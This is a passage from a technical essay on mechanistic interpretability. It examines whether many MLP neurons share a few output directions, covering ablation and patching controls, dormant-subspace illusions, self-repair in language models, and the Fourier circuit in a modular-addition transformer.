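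Their generation experiment is more concrete evidence of structure. They expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories. They then generated a continuation by using the same weights to combine the model's logits after those histories, without showing the model the target prompt again. The continuations read well and used information from the prompt. Even when the histories were random jumbles of tokens, the predictions were closer to the full model's than the same model's predictions were when it saw only the last five tokens. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) bases a learning algorithm on the same property.

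All this concerns the model's behaviour across contexts and implies little about transformer neurons, and Mamba-1.4b isn't a transformer. Suppose every neuron writes in one direction, so that the logits in any context are a multiple of a single vector. With two histories and two futures, the multiples could be 1 and 0 after the first history and 0 and 1 after the second, which gives a matrix of rank two. With more histories and futures the rank can grow without limit, and Golowich and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the width limit does not imply their result. Conversely, a model that ignored the history would have a matrix with identical rows, and so of rank one, however many directions its neurons wrote in.

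### Untrained, random and shuffled controls

The limits above give the highest possible rank. Judging whether a spectrum is unusually steep also requires a baseline.

An untrained network with the same architecture shows what the initial weights produce. But its unembedding is also untrained, so it usually lacks the steep spectrum of a trained W_U. The comparison can therefore make overlap in W_L that comes from W_U look like something the neurons learned.

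Random directions with matched norms avoid this problem because they go through the trained W_U, as in the earlier comparison with random output vectors. Each random vector has the same length as the one it replaces, because a few long vectors can dominate the spectrum. Repeating the random draw shows how much the result varies.

Shuffling the output weights keeps the trained values, including any unusually large ones, but the result depends on how one shuffles:

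- Shuffling the entries within each neuron's output vector preserves its length. It also spreads out any coordinate of the residual stream that many neurons use heavily, so a spectrum steeper than this control may only reflect a few large coordinates.
- Shuffling each coordinate's weights across neurons preserves the size of that coordinate and breaks up the combinations within a neuron. If the shared direction lies along a single coordinate, it survives. In the earlier six-neuron example the squared size along the first direction would stay at 48, and the control would hide real overlap.
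- Reassigning whole output vectors to different neurons only reorders the columns of W_L, which leaves every singular value unchanged. It is useless as a control for the weights, but it can help in an analysis that includes activations, because it breaks the link between when a neuron fires and what it writes.

Of these controls, random directions with matched norms seem the best default for W_L, and the first kind of shuffle is a useful check when some weights are very large.

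### Low-dimensional computation with random internal weights

None of these controls covers a network that has learned a task with untrained neurons. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, built such networks by freezing the attention and MLP weights of small transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the unembedding. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these networks reached 100% median accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, finding the value paired with a marker in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance.

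Zhong and Andreas then measured how much of the variance of the hidden states lies in the top ten principal components. If the variance were spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions, ten of them would hold about 1%. After the second layer, the median shares were:

| Task | Random internal weights | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 44.7% | 13.8% |
| Ten-digit addition | 63.5% | 87.3% |
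| Finding a value in a list | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Balancing parentheses | 80.9% | 98.2% |

The ten coordinates with the most variance held less than 4% in every random network, so the low-dimensional subspace is spread over many coordinates. (Zhong and Andreas call these coordinates "neurons", but they are entries of the hidden state, not MLP units.)

Zhong and Andreas sketch constructions showing that a two-layer transformer can solve each task with a small, fixed number of internal dimensions, for example six or fewer for modular addition. Transformers with random internal weights did much worse when the task needed more dimensions. When the researchers trained such a transformer's embeddings to imitate another transformer, the error rose sharply as the other transformer's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

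In the frozen networks, the MLP neurons' output vectors are still random and spread over all the dimensions they can reach. The low dimension of the hidden states must therefore come from the trained embeddings, which determine the layers' inputs and so how strongly the neurons fire together. Some of it probably comes directly from the embeddings, which the residual stream carries forward. In modular addition, the top ten components already accounted for 72.9% of the variance before the first layer.

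A low-dimensional hidden state is thus weak evidence that neurons have learned to share output directions. For a small model, one can estimate how much of the concentration comes from training the internal weights by training a second copy on the same task with those weights frozen and comparing the two. In three of the four tasks above, the fully trained network was considerably more concentrated than the frozen one.

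## Testing whether the hidden computation uses the subspace

A W_L that is more concentrated than the random controls shows where the neurons write. It leaves open when each neuron fires, and so what the layer computes. Suppose a network has one input number x and three neurons that write to the same output direction:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 the neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. Without the second neuron the output is 2. A singular value decomposition of the output weights has only one component here, but all three neurons are needed. The graph of the output is flat up to x = 0, then rises with slope 1, with slope 2 from x = 1, and with slope 1 again from x = 2. A ReLU neuron with one input can bend the graph at only one point, so two neurons cannot produce these three bends.

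The answer also depends on which inputs occur. If x is always at least 2, all three neurons are on, so the output is x + (x − 1) − (x − 2) = x + 1, which a single neuron can compute as ReLU(x + 1). If x never exceeds 2, the third neuron never fires, and deleting it doesn't change the output.

### Comparing what the neurons read

The cheapest test needs only the weights. Let neuron i have input weights r_i and bias b_i, so that its activation on a residual stream vector x is ReLU(r_i · x + b_i). Two such neurons merge exactly when r_2 = c r_1 and b_2 = c b_1 for the same positive number c. Writing z for r_1 · x + b_1, and using the fact that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) when c is positive:

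w_1 ReLU(z) + w_2 ReLU(cz) = (w_1 + c w_2) ReLU(z)

The output vectors w_1 and w_2 can point in any direction. Apart from trivial cases, such as a neuron whose weights are all zero, no other pair can be merged into a single neuron for every possible input. If the weights and biases are not proportional, the two neurons have different activation boundaries, and a single neuron has only one. If c is negative, they share a boundary but activate on opposite sides of it, whereas a single neuron outputs zero on one side.

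Whether two neurons can be merged depends on their biases as well as their input weights. A neuron with input weights (3, 6) and bias −3 always fires three times as strongly as one with weights (1, 2) and bias −1, so the two can be merged. If the first neuron's bias were −1 instead, they could not be merged, because the first would switch on much earlier. In the three-neuron example, all the input weights are equal and only the biases differ, so comparing input weights alone would make the neurons look like duplicates.

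GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, does not scale in this way, so c must be 1. In a gated MLP, the projection that passes through the nonlinearity must be the same for both neurons, but the other projection may differ by any factor, even a negative one.

Exact proportionality is rare in trained networks, so the next step is to record activations on real inputs and compare when the neurons fire, where they switch on and how closely their activations agree. The error from merging the neurons is a better test than their correlation. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the activations of the first two neurons in the example have a correlation of 0.96, although the second supplies half of the output at x = 3. The best-fitting multiple of the first neuron's activation still differs from the second's activation by about 30% of the second's root-mean-square size.

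### Intervening on the subspace

These comparisons say nothing about whether the rest of the network uses what the neurons write. Finding out requires changing the layer's output and running the rest of the network. Let m be the layer's output at one position, m̄ its average over a dataset, and P the projection onto the shared output subspace. Two of the tests are:

keep only the subspace: m̄ + P(m − m̄)

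remove only the subspace: m − P(m − m̄)

If the model still does the task when only the subspace is kept, the task does not need the variation in the rest of the layer's output. The test does not measure how many neurons the task needs. In the three-neuron example, every neuron writes inside the subspace, so the test leaves the layer's output unchanged. The usual control keeps a random subspace of the same dimension, but this is a weak comparison because a random ten-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream holds on average only 0.24% of a vector's squared length. A stricter control keeps the leading components of the layer's output on unrelated text.

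Removing the subspace tests whether the model needs it. A drop in performance could mean that the model has lost information, but any disturbance of that size might do the same damage. The control therefore has to match the size of the disturbance as well as the dimension of the subspace, because removing a random subspace of equal dimension usually disturbs the residual stream far less.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built such a control for whole blocks of image classifiers. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector to the residual stream. Their control adds the same vector with its coordinates shuffled, which preserves its length but not its relation to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, which mixes attention with another kind of sequence layer, removing a block this way lowered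 accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The effects of the real and shuffled vectors differed by less than 0.05 points on average. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, some real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. So the control can detect lost content, and it detected very little in MambaVision. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for shared neuron outputs, but it would be easy.

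A third test replaces the activations, or the layer's output, with values from a proposed formula. For the three-neuron example, the formula could be "0 below 0, then x, then 2x − 1, then x + 1". If the model performs as before on inputs not used to fit the formula, the formula is accurate enough for the later computation. The neurons may still produce these values in a way the formula doesn't describe, since it has no terms for individual neurons. A suitable control is a formula with the same form and number of fitted coefficients that should fail, such as one with the wrong thresholds. Replacing the output with its average gives the baseline for having no formula.

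The fourth test swaps in the subspace's value from another input. With B as the current input and A as the other:

m_B + P(m_A − m_B)

This test is the most specific of the four because the swap should produce a particular new answer. Feucht and colleagues trained their 16-dimensional addition subspace to pass this test, and the two-answer transformer discussed later has a version of it. Useful controls are swaps in a random subspace of equal dimension, and swaps between inputs that should have the same value in the subspace, which should leave the answer unchanged. Neither control rules out that the swap changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, a problem discussed below.

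### Removing neurons singly, in pairs and as a group

The four tests above treat the layer's output as a whole. To find out whether individual neurons are spare, one has to remove neurons.

Removing one neuron at a time measures what each neuron adds while all the others are present, so it misses neurons that can substitute for each other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses the general problem as overdetermination, where either of two causes would be enough for an effect.

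Removing pairs can reveal this. If D is the damage from a removal, the interaction between neurons i and j is

D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j)

A positive value suggests that each neuron partly compensates for the loss of the other, but the value depends on how one measures damage. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 logits and two neurons each add 2 logits to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both leaves −1, so the model answers incorrectly. The neurons look substitutable if damage is measured by accuracy. However, the lead falls by 2 logits when either neuron is removed and by 4 when both are, so there is no interaction in logits and neither neuron compensates for the other. It is therefore safer to measure interactions in logit differences.

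Testing every pair of neurons becomes impractical as layers get wider. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and one of 14,336 has about 103 million. The overlap score can narrow the search to neurons that write to the same subspace, but this may miss substitutes that contribute to the answer in another way.

Removing the whole group shows how much the model depends on the neurons together, but not what each neuron does. Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type from MambaVision did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled disturbances to the same blocks compounded much less, so the size of the disturbances alone does not explain the extra damage. For adjacent pairs of blocks, however, a control that also kept the two disturbances aligned with each other reproduced most of it. Two components can therefore appear to interact because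 removing them disturbs the model in the same direction.

The control for all these removals is a set of neurons matched for output strength. These can be neurons from the same layer with a similar product of root-mean-square activation and length of the centred column of W_L. Without matching, neurons picked for their strong outputs will usually matter more than random ones, whether or not the shared direction is relevant. The controls should also be active on the task's inputs, since removing an inactive neuron has no effect.

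### Choosing what replaces a removed activation

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. ReLU neurons are a partial exception because they often output exactly zero. The exception doesn't cover a neuron that is always on, since setting it to zero also removes a constant that the rest of the network may rely on.

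Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete only the information that varies across the dataset. The choice of dataset therefore determines what is removed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the activation with a constant found by optimisation.

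In the three-neuron example, let x be spread evenly between 2 and 4. The second neuron's activation is x − 1, which averages 2. At x = 3, setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 4 to 2, but setting it to its average (mean ablation) changes nothing, because the activation is already 2. At x = 4, mean ablation lowers the output from 5 to 4. Mean ablation therefore has to be tested on several inputs, since a single input could make the neuron appear to contribute nothing.

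Mean and resample ablation usually keep the network closer to its normal states than zero ablation does, but they don't guarantee it. If a neuron is at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half, its mean of 5 never occurs. Resampling uses real values but can combine them in ways that never occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which the normal states form a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. They prove that combining coordinates in this way can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

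*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes an automatic check for abnormal states. It fits a Gaussian to a component's normal activations and flags any altered activation whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2. This distance measures how many standard deviations an activation is from the mean, accounting for correlations between coordinates. The default threshold looks far too low for anything but a very small subspace. If normal activations follow a ten-dimensional Gaussian, about 95% of them have a distance above 2. Setting the threshold from the distances of held-out normal activations would avoid this problem.

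### Swaps that succeed through a dormant pathway

A swap can change the answer exactly as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when the swap is along a direction in the hidden activations, before W_out.

For a swap along a direction v to work, the activation's component along v must differ between the two inputs, and moving along v must be able to change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated directions: a disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on later computation, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs. A swap along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

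Their smallest example has one input, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units hold (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the network copies x. The third unit carries the signal, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. When x = 1, swapping in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the correct output for x = 5, even though the swap leaves the unit that normally carries the signal unchanged.

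An MLP layer's activations can change in many ways without affecting its output, because the layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, W_out maps 3,072 activations to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 Small with sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, along the lines of "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Anna". The model uses the order of the two names to find it. The researchers trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP so that swapping along it would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They measured how much of the logit difference between the names each swap removed, where 100% leaves the model undecided on average:

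| What they swapped | MLP activations, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "the part that later computation reads" means the part visible to three attention heads that earlier work identified as using the name order. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect does not require anything the layer has learned.

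They propose the comparison in the table's second row as a safeguard. It involves splitting v into a part in the nullspace of W_out, which the matrix maps to zero, and a remaining part, then repeating the swap with only the remaining part. They also recommend searching in the residual stream and checking the result by other means, such as finding which components write to the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the safeguard can reject directions that everyone agrees are genuine. In the three-unit network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it outside the nullspace is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the full effect. They argue that normal activations often vary within the nullspace,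 so a real representation can lie partly there.

That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. The same vector gives exactly 5 when rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code. Rescaling therefore reduces the loss, although Wu and colleagues state that it would increase it. The safeguard still fails in the three-unit network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. Because the network has a single output, only one direction lies outside the nullspace, and a full swap along it swaps the output. The check can be more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions lie outside the nullspace of W_out.

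Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They note that the percentage measure can reach 50% when a probability merely moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that consistently removes half of the difference matters even if it flips few answers by itself. Both points are fair, and the dispute is partly about whether to call the effect an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry. The −8% seems the most informative result about what the model does on normal inputs. The layer could still contain two real signals that cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely but can't exclude.

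The problem is smaller for shared output directions than for directions among the hidden activations. Swapping components of the layer's output happens after W_out, so nothing in the nullspace of W_out can contribute. In the last layer, one can go further and swap components of the centred logits, where every direction changes the prediction.

Dormant units can make an intervention's result misleading even without a nullspace. Grant and colleagues construct a small ReLU network that separates two classes, then add the average difference between the classes to an example of the second class. The network now assigns the example to the first class, but only because the change activates a hidden unit that is inactive on every normal example of either class. When they move the altered state back into the range of normal first-class states, the effect disappears. They suggest checking whether an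 intervention turns on ReLU units that are normally off in that context, and reporting how far it moves the network from its normal states.

### Compensation by later components

The opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can have little effect even when the component matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's effect on the logits in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logits. The total effect is how far the logits move when one replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most cases, even though damage can spread through later layers and make it larger.

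When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was a middle layer, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The two responses have different implications for whether a component is idle. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is the component's net contribution on normal inputs. If a backup instead adds 0.7 only when the component is missing, the logit also falls by 0.3, but the component was contributing the full 1. Because the drop is the same, distinguishing the cases requires comparing the later components' outputs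 before and after the removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much models compensate when a single attention head is removed, using general text and several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

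A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. In Pythia-160M, the responsible neurons varied with context, and no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

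Some self-repair doesn't involve later layers. Removing a component often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every other contribution. For example, if a component contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15 and removing it lowers the divisor by 2%, the logit drops by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The same effect can occur when neurons in the last MLP layer are removed, even though no later layer can compensate for them.

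More recent work suggests that part of this compensation is a side effect of how models normally run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The next layer opposed a layer's output more strongly when the researchers doubled that output in the next layer's input, and less strongly when they removed it. In some early layers, removing it turned the opposition into support. GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show the pattern, so results on compensation in one family may not carry over to another.

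Holding the later layers and the normalisation at their original values during the removal separates a neuron's own contribution from these responses. This excludes any effect the neuron has through later layers, so the test is worth running both with and without these values fixed. One can also remove the suspected substitutes at the same time as the neuron. The modular addition network does not have this problem, because it has no layer after its MLP and no normalisation.

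## Worked case: 512 neurons and ten output directions in modular addition

The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues is the clearest case of many neurons sharing a few output directions, because researchers know both which directions the neurons write to and most of what they compute.

The network reads two numbers a and b between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. For 100 and 20 the answer is 7. An attention layer with four heads brings information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign, where 512 ReLU neurons process it. The residual stream has 128 dimensions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs but only began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

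### Two output dimensions per frequency

The network handles numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let ω = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the point (cos ωa, sin ωa) on a circle, and adding numbers means adding angles. Nanda and colleagues found that the logit for a possible answer c is close to a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(ω(a + b − c))

with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The addition formula for cosines splits it into two products:

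cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

The inputs a and b appear only in the first factor of each product, and c only in the second. So for one frequency, the logits are always a weighted sum of two fixed patterns over the 113 answers, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc), and a and b determine only the weights. Both patterns are needed because with cos(ωc) alone, the answers 5 and 108 would always get the same logit, as 108 is −5 modulo 113.

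The two patterns for each frequency have equal length and are orthogonal to each other and to the patterns of other frequencies, so five frequencies span ten dimensions. Each pattern sums to zero over the answers, so centring over tokens leaves it unchanged.

In principle one frequency could do the task, but the right answer would barely outscore the closest wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two terms clearly separates the two answers. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, ended up with three or four frequencies, and so six or eight output dimensions.

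Nanda and colleagues found the ten directions with a Fourier transform over the logit axis, which measures how much of each cosine and sine pattern the columns of W_L contain. These directions leave a residual below 0.55% of the norm of W_L. If each direction is much stronger than that residual, principal component analysis without subtracting the mean over neurons would find almost the same ten-dimensional subspace.

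A singular value decomposition need not find the Fourier axes, though. In the plane of one frequency, a neuron's column is a shifted cosine, r cos(ωc + ψ), which corresponds to a point at distance r from the origin and an angle set by ψ. If the points are spread evenly around the origin, the two singular values are equal, and the decomposition returns cos(ωc + δ) and sin(ωc + δ) for an arbitrary shift δ. If two frequencies have similar strength, a component can mix them, and its plot over the answers would look like an irregular wave. The Fourier axes avoid this because they are fixed in advance, but one has to suspect a periodic structure to try them.

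### Checks on the hidden side

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the cosines and sines of ωa and ωb, with a single frequency ω, accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the activation. The same frequency appears on the output side. For example, 44 neurons belong to frequency 14, and their columns in W_L contain almost nothing except the cosine and sine patterns for k = 14.

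W_L multiplies each output pattern by a weighted sum of the neuron activations, and Nanda and colleagues computed these ten sums. If the account above is right, the sum for cos(ωc) should be a multiple of cos(ω(a + b)), and the sum for sin(ωc) a multiple of sin(ω(a + b)). Over all input pairs, these predictions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each sum.

They also changed the network in several ways and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

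| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) terms of the polynomials | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with five fitted cosine terms | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

A uniform guess over the 113 answers has a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than that without the ten directions.

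The rows that keep or remove the ten directions are weaker evidence than they appear, because their results follow almost entirely from the weights. W_L is close to zero outside those directions, so removing the rest of the activations can hardly change the logits, and removing the ten directions leaves the logits close to zero. The result for the cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) terms is more informative about the hidden computation, because it shows that the network needs only the part of each activation that depends on the sum, and that the rest slightly disturbs the answer. None of these tests removes neurons, so they don't show how many of the 512 are necessary.

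The concentration in a few frequencies developed gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked the Fourier components of W_L during training, which became much sparser between roughly 9,400 and 14,000 passes. During that period, weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, was removing what the network had memorised about individual training pairs. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks did not learn to generalise.

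### Why dozens of neurons share two dimensions

On average, about 87 of the 433 neurons share each pair of output dimensions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains what such a group does in a simpler transformer. That model also has 512 neurons, but it adds modulo 59 and has constant attention, so the MLP layer always receives equal shares of both numbers.

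Write ω = 2πk/59. Adding two cosines gives

cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2)

and the sines behave the same way. Apart from a constant, neuron i of frequency k therefore receives

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ_i)

where φ_i is the neuron's input phase. Its column in W_L is r_i cos(ωc + ψ_i), with ψ_i as its output phase. The measured output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

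A single neuron can't produce the right answer for every a and b, because its column always peaks at the same answer. Adding copies with the same phase doesn't help. To make the peak move with a + b, the layer needs neurons with different phases, so that a different part of the group fires for each sum.

The factor with a − b is common to the whole group, so its size can be set aside. (When it is negative, the cosine inside the ReLU changes sign. This is the same as shifting every φ_i by half a turn, which leaves the result below unchanged.) Writing s for ω(a + b)/2, the group adds the following to the logit of answer c:

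Σ r_i ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)) cos(ωc + 2φ_i)

If the phases cover the whole circle, one can read this sum as a set of thin rectangles under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, at position φ_i and with width r_i. The total area approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π.

To solve it, substitute θ = s + φ, which turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − ω(a + b − c)). The addition formula splits this into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry, and the ReLU removes everything outside −π/2 to π/2. What remains is

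cos(ω(a + b − c)) ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, from −π/2 to π/2,

and the integral here equals 2/3. So the group as a whole produces (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)), the logit term that no member can produce alone.

Yip and colleagues used the trained weights to check how closely the sum over neurons matches the integral. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and the x/2 part integrates to zero, they measured the error on the |x|/2 part. For the four frequencies of their main model, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5% of the integral's average size.

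They also derived an error bound that holds for all inputs without testing any of them. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so within a rectangle the curve's height differs from its height at φ_i by at most twice the distance from φ_i. Adding up these worst-case differences, and allowing for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives a bound of 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. This is at least ten times the actual error, because the calculation doesn't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring regions. But any bound under 100% is better than assuming that the group outputs nothing, and the computation this one requires grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

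Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies.

### How evenly the phases must be spread

For one frequency in the main model, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues call this roughly uniform, but the gaps between independent random phases would also have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. However, about 116 random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of around 30%, not 5%. Either the weights compensate for the uneven gaps, or the phases are arranged better than the gaps suggest.

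He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show which features of the arrangement matter. They replace ReLU with squaring, which makes the sum exact. A neuron with phase φ then contributes an amount proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The term cos(ω(a + b − c)) is the same for every neuron with the same frequency, so it adds up across them. The other two terms depend on each neuron's phase φ. If the neurons are equally strong, these terms cancel whenever cos 2φ, sin 2φ, cos 4φ and sin 4φ each average to zero over the group. Evenly spaced phases meet this condition, but other arrangements can too.

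In a ReLU network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23, He and colleagues found these averages close to zero. Squaring was also a reasonable substitute for ReLU. When they replaced the trained network's activation function with x², |x| or x⁴, without retraining, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4%, the chance level for 23 answers.

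These formulas also suggest the minimum number of neurons a frequency needs. With a squaring activation, three equally strong neurons at phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees cancel the unwanted terms exactly. With ReLU, five evenly spaced phases keep the error below 11% of the integral's peak for every input. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons with a sine activation can solve the whole task exactly for any fixed number of summands, while the width of a ReLU network must grow in proportion to that number.

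So the task probably needs far fewer than 87 neurons per frequency, although the neurons aren't duplicates. Deleting most of them from the trained network still might not work, because the remaining neurons would need suitable phases and larger weights, and nothing in training favored those.

The surplus likely comes from how the neurons develop. He and colleagues show that when the initial weights are small, each neuron learns almost independently of the others. All frequencies grow in a neuron at first, but the one that starts large, with an output phase already close to double the input phase, outgrows the rest. Random initial weights therefore spread the neurons over frequencies and phases, and a neuron acquires a frequency regardless of whether that frequency already has enough neurons.

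*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved a version of this for squared activations and training on all possible pairs. For any operation where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the learned phases are uniform and independent of the frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also derives single frequencies and matching phases, starting from the statistics of the training data.

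### Why ten dimensions and not 112

The 512-neuron network of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies that exist modulo 23. Its neurons' outputs therefore span 22 dimensions, the most that 23 centred logits allow. These neurons also overlap heavily, with about 47 per frequency, but their outputs are not confined to a low-dimensional subspace.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer, squared activations and at least 4(P − 1) neurons, where P is the modulus. If such a network maximises its margin, every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The margin is the lead of the right answer over the closest wrong one for weights of a given size. For P = 113, using every frequency would take 448 neurons and produce 112 output dimensions.

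McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies if they receive each number as a separate input unit. Networks with a trainable embedding, like Nanda's transformer, or a second hidden layer learn only a handful. Across many moduli, the number of frequencies in these networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers prove that about that many randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin. They do not know why the embedding has this effect, and they leave open how many ReLU neurons each frequency needs.

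The ten dimensions therefore seem to depend on the architecture as much as on the task.

### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several other groups. Their main example is S5, the group of all 120 ways of reordering five items. Combining two reorderings means applying one after the other, and the result can depend on which is applied first.

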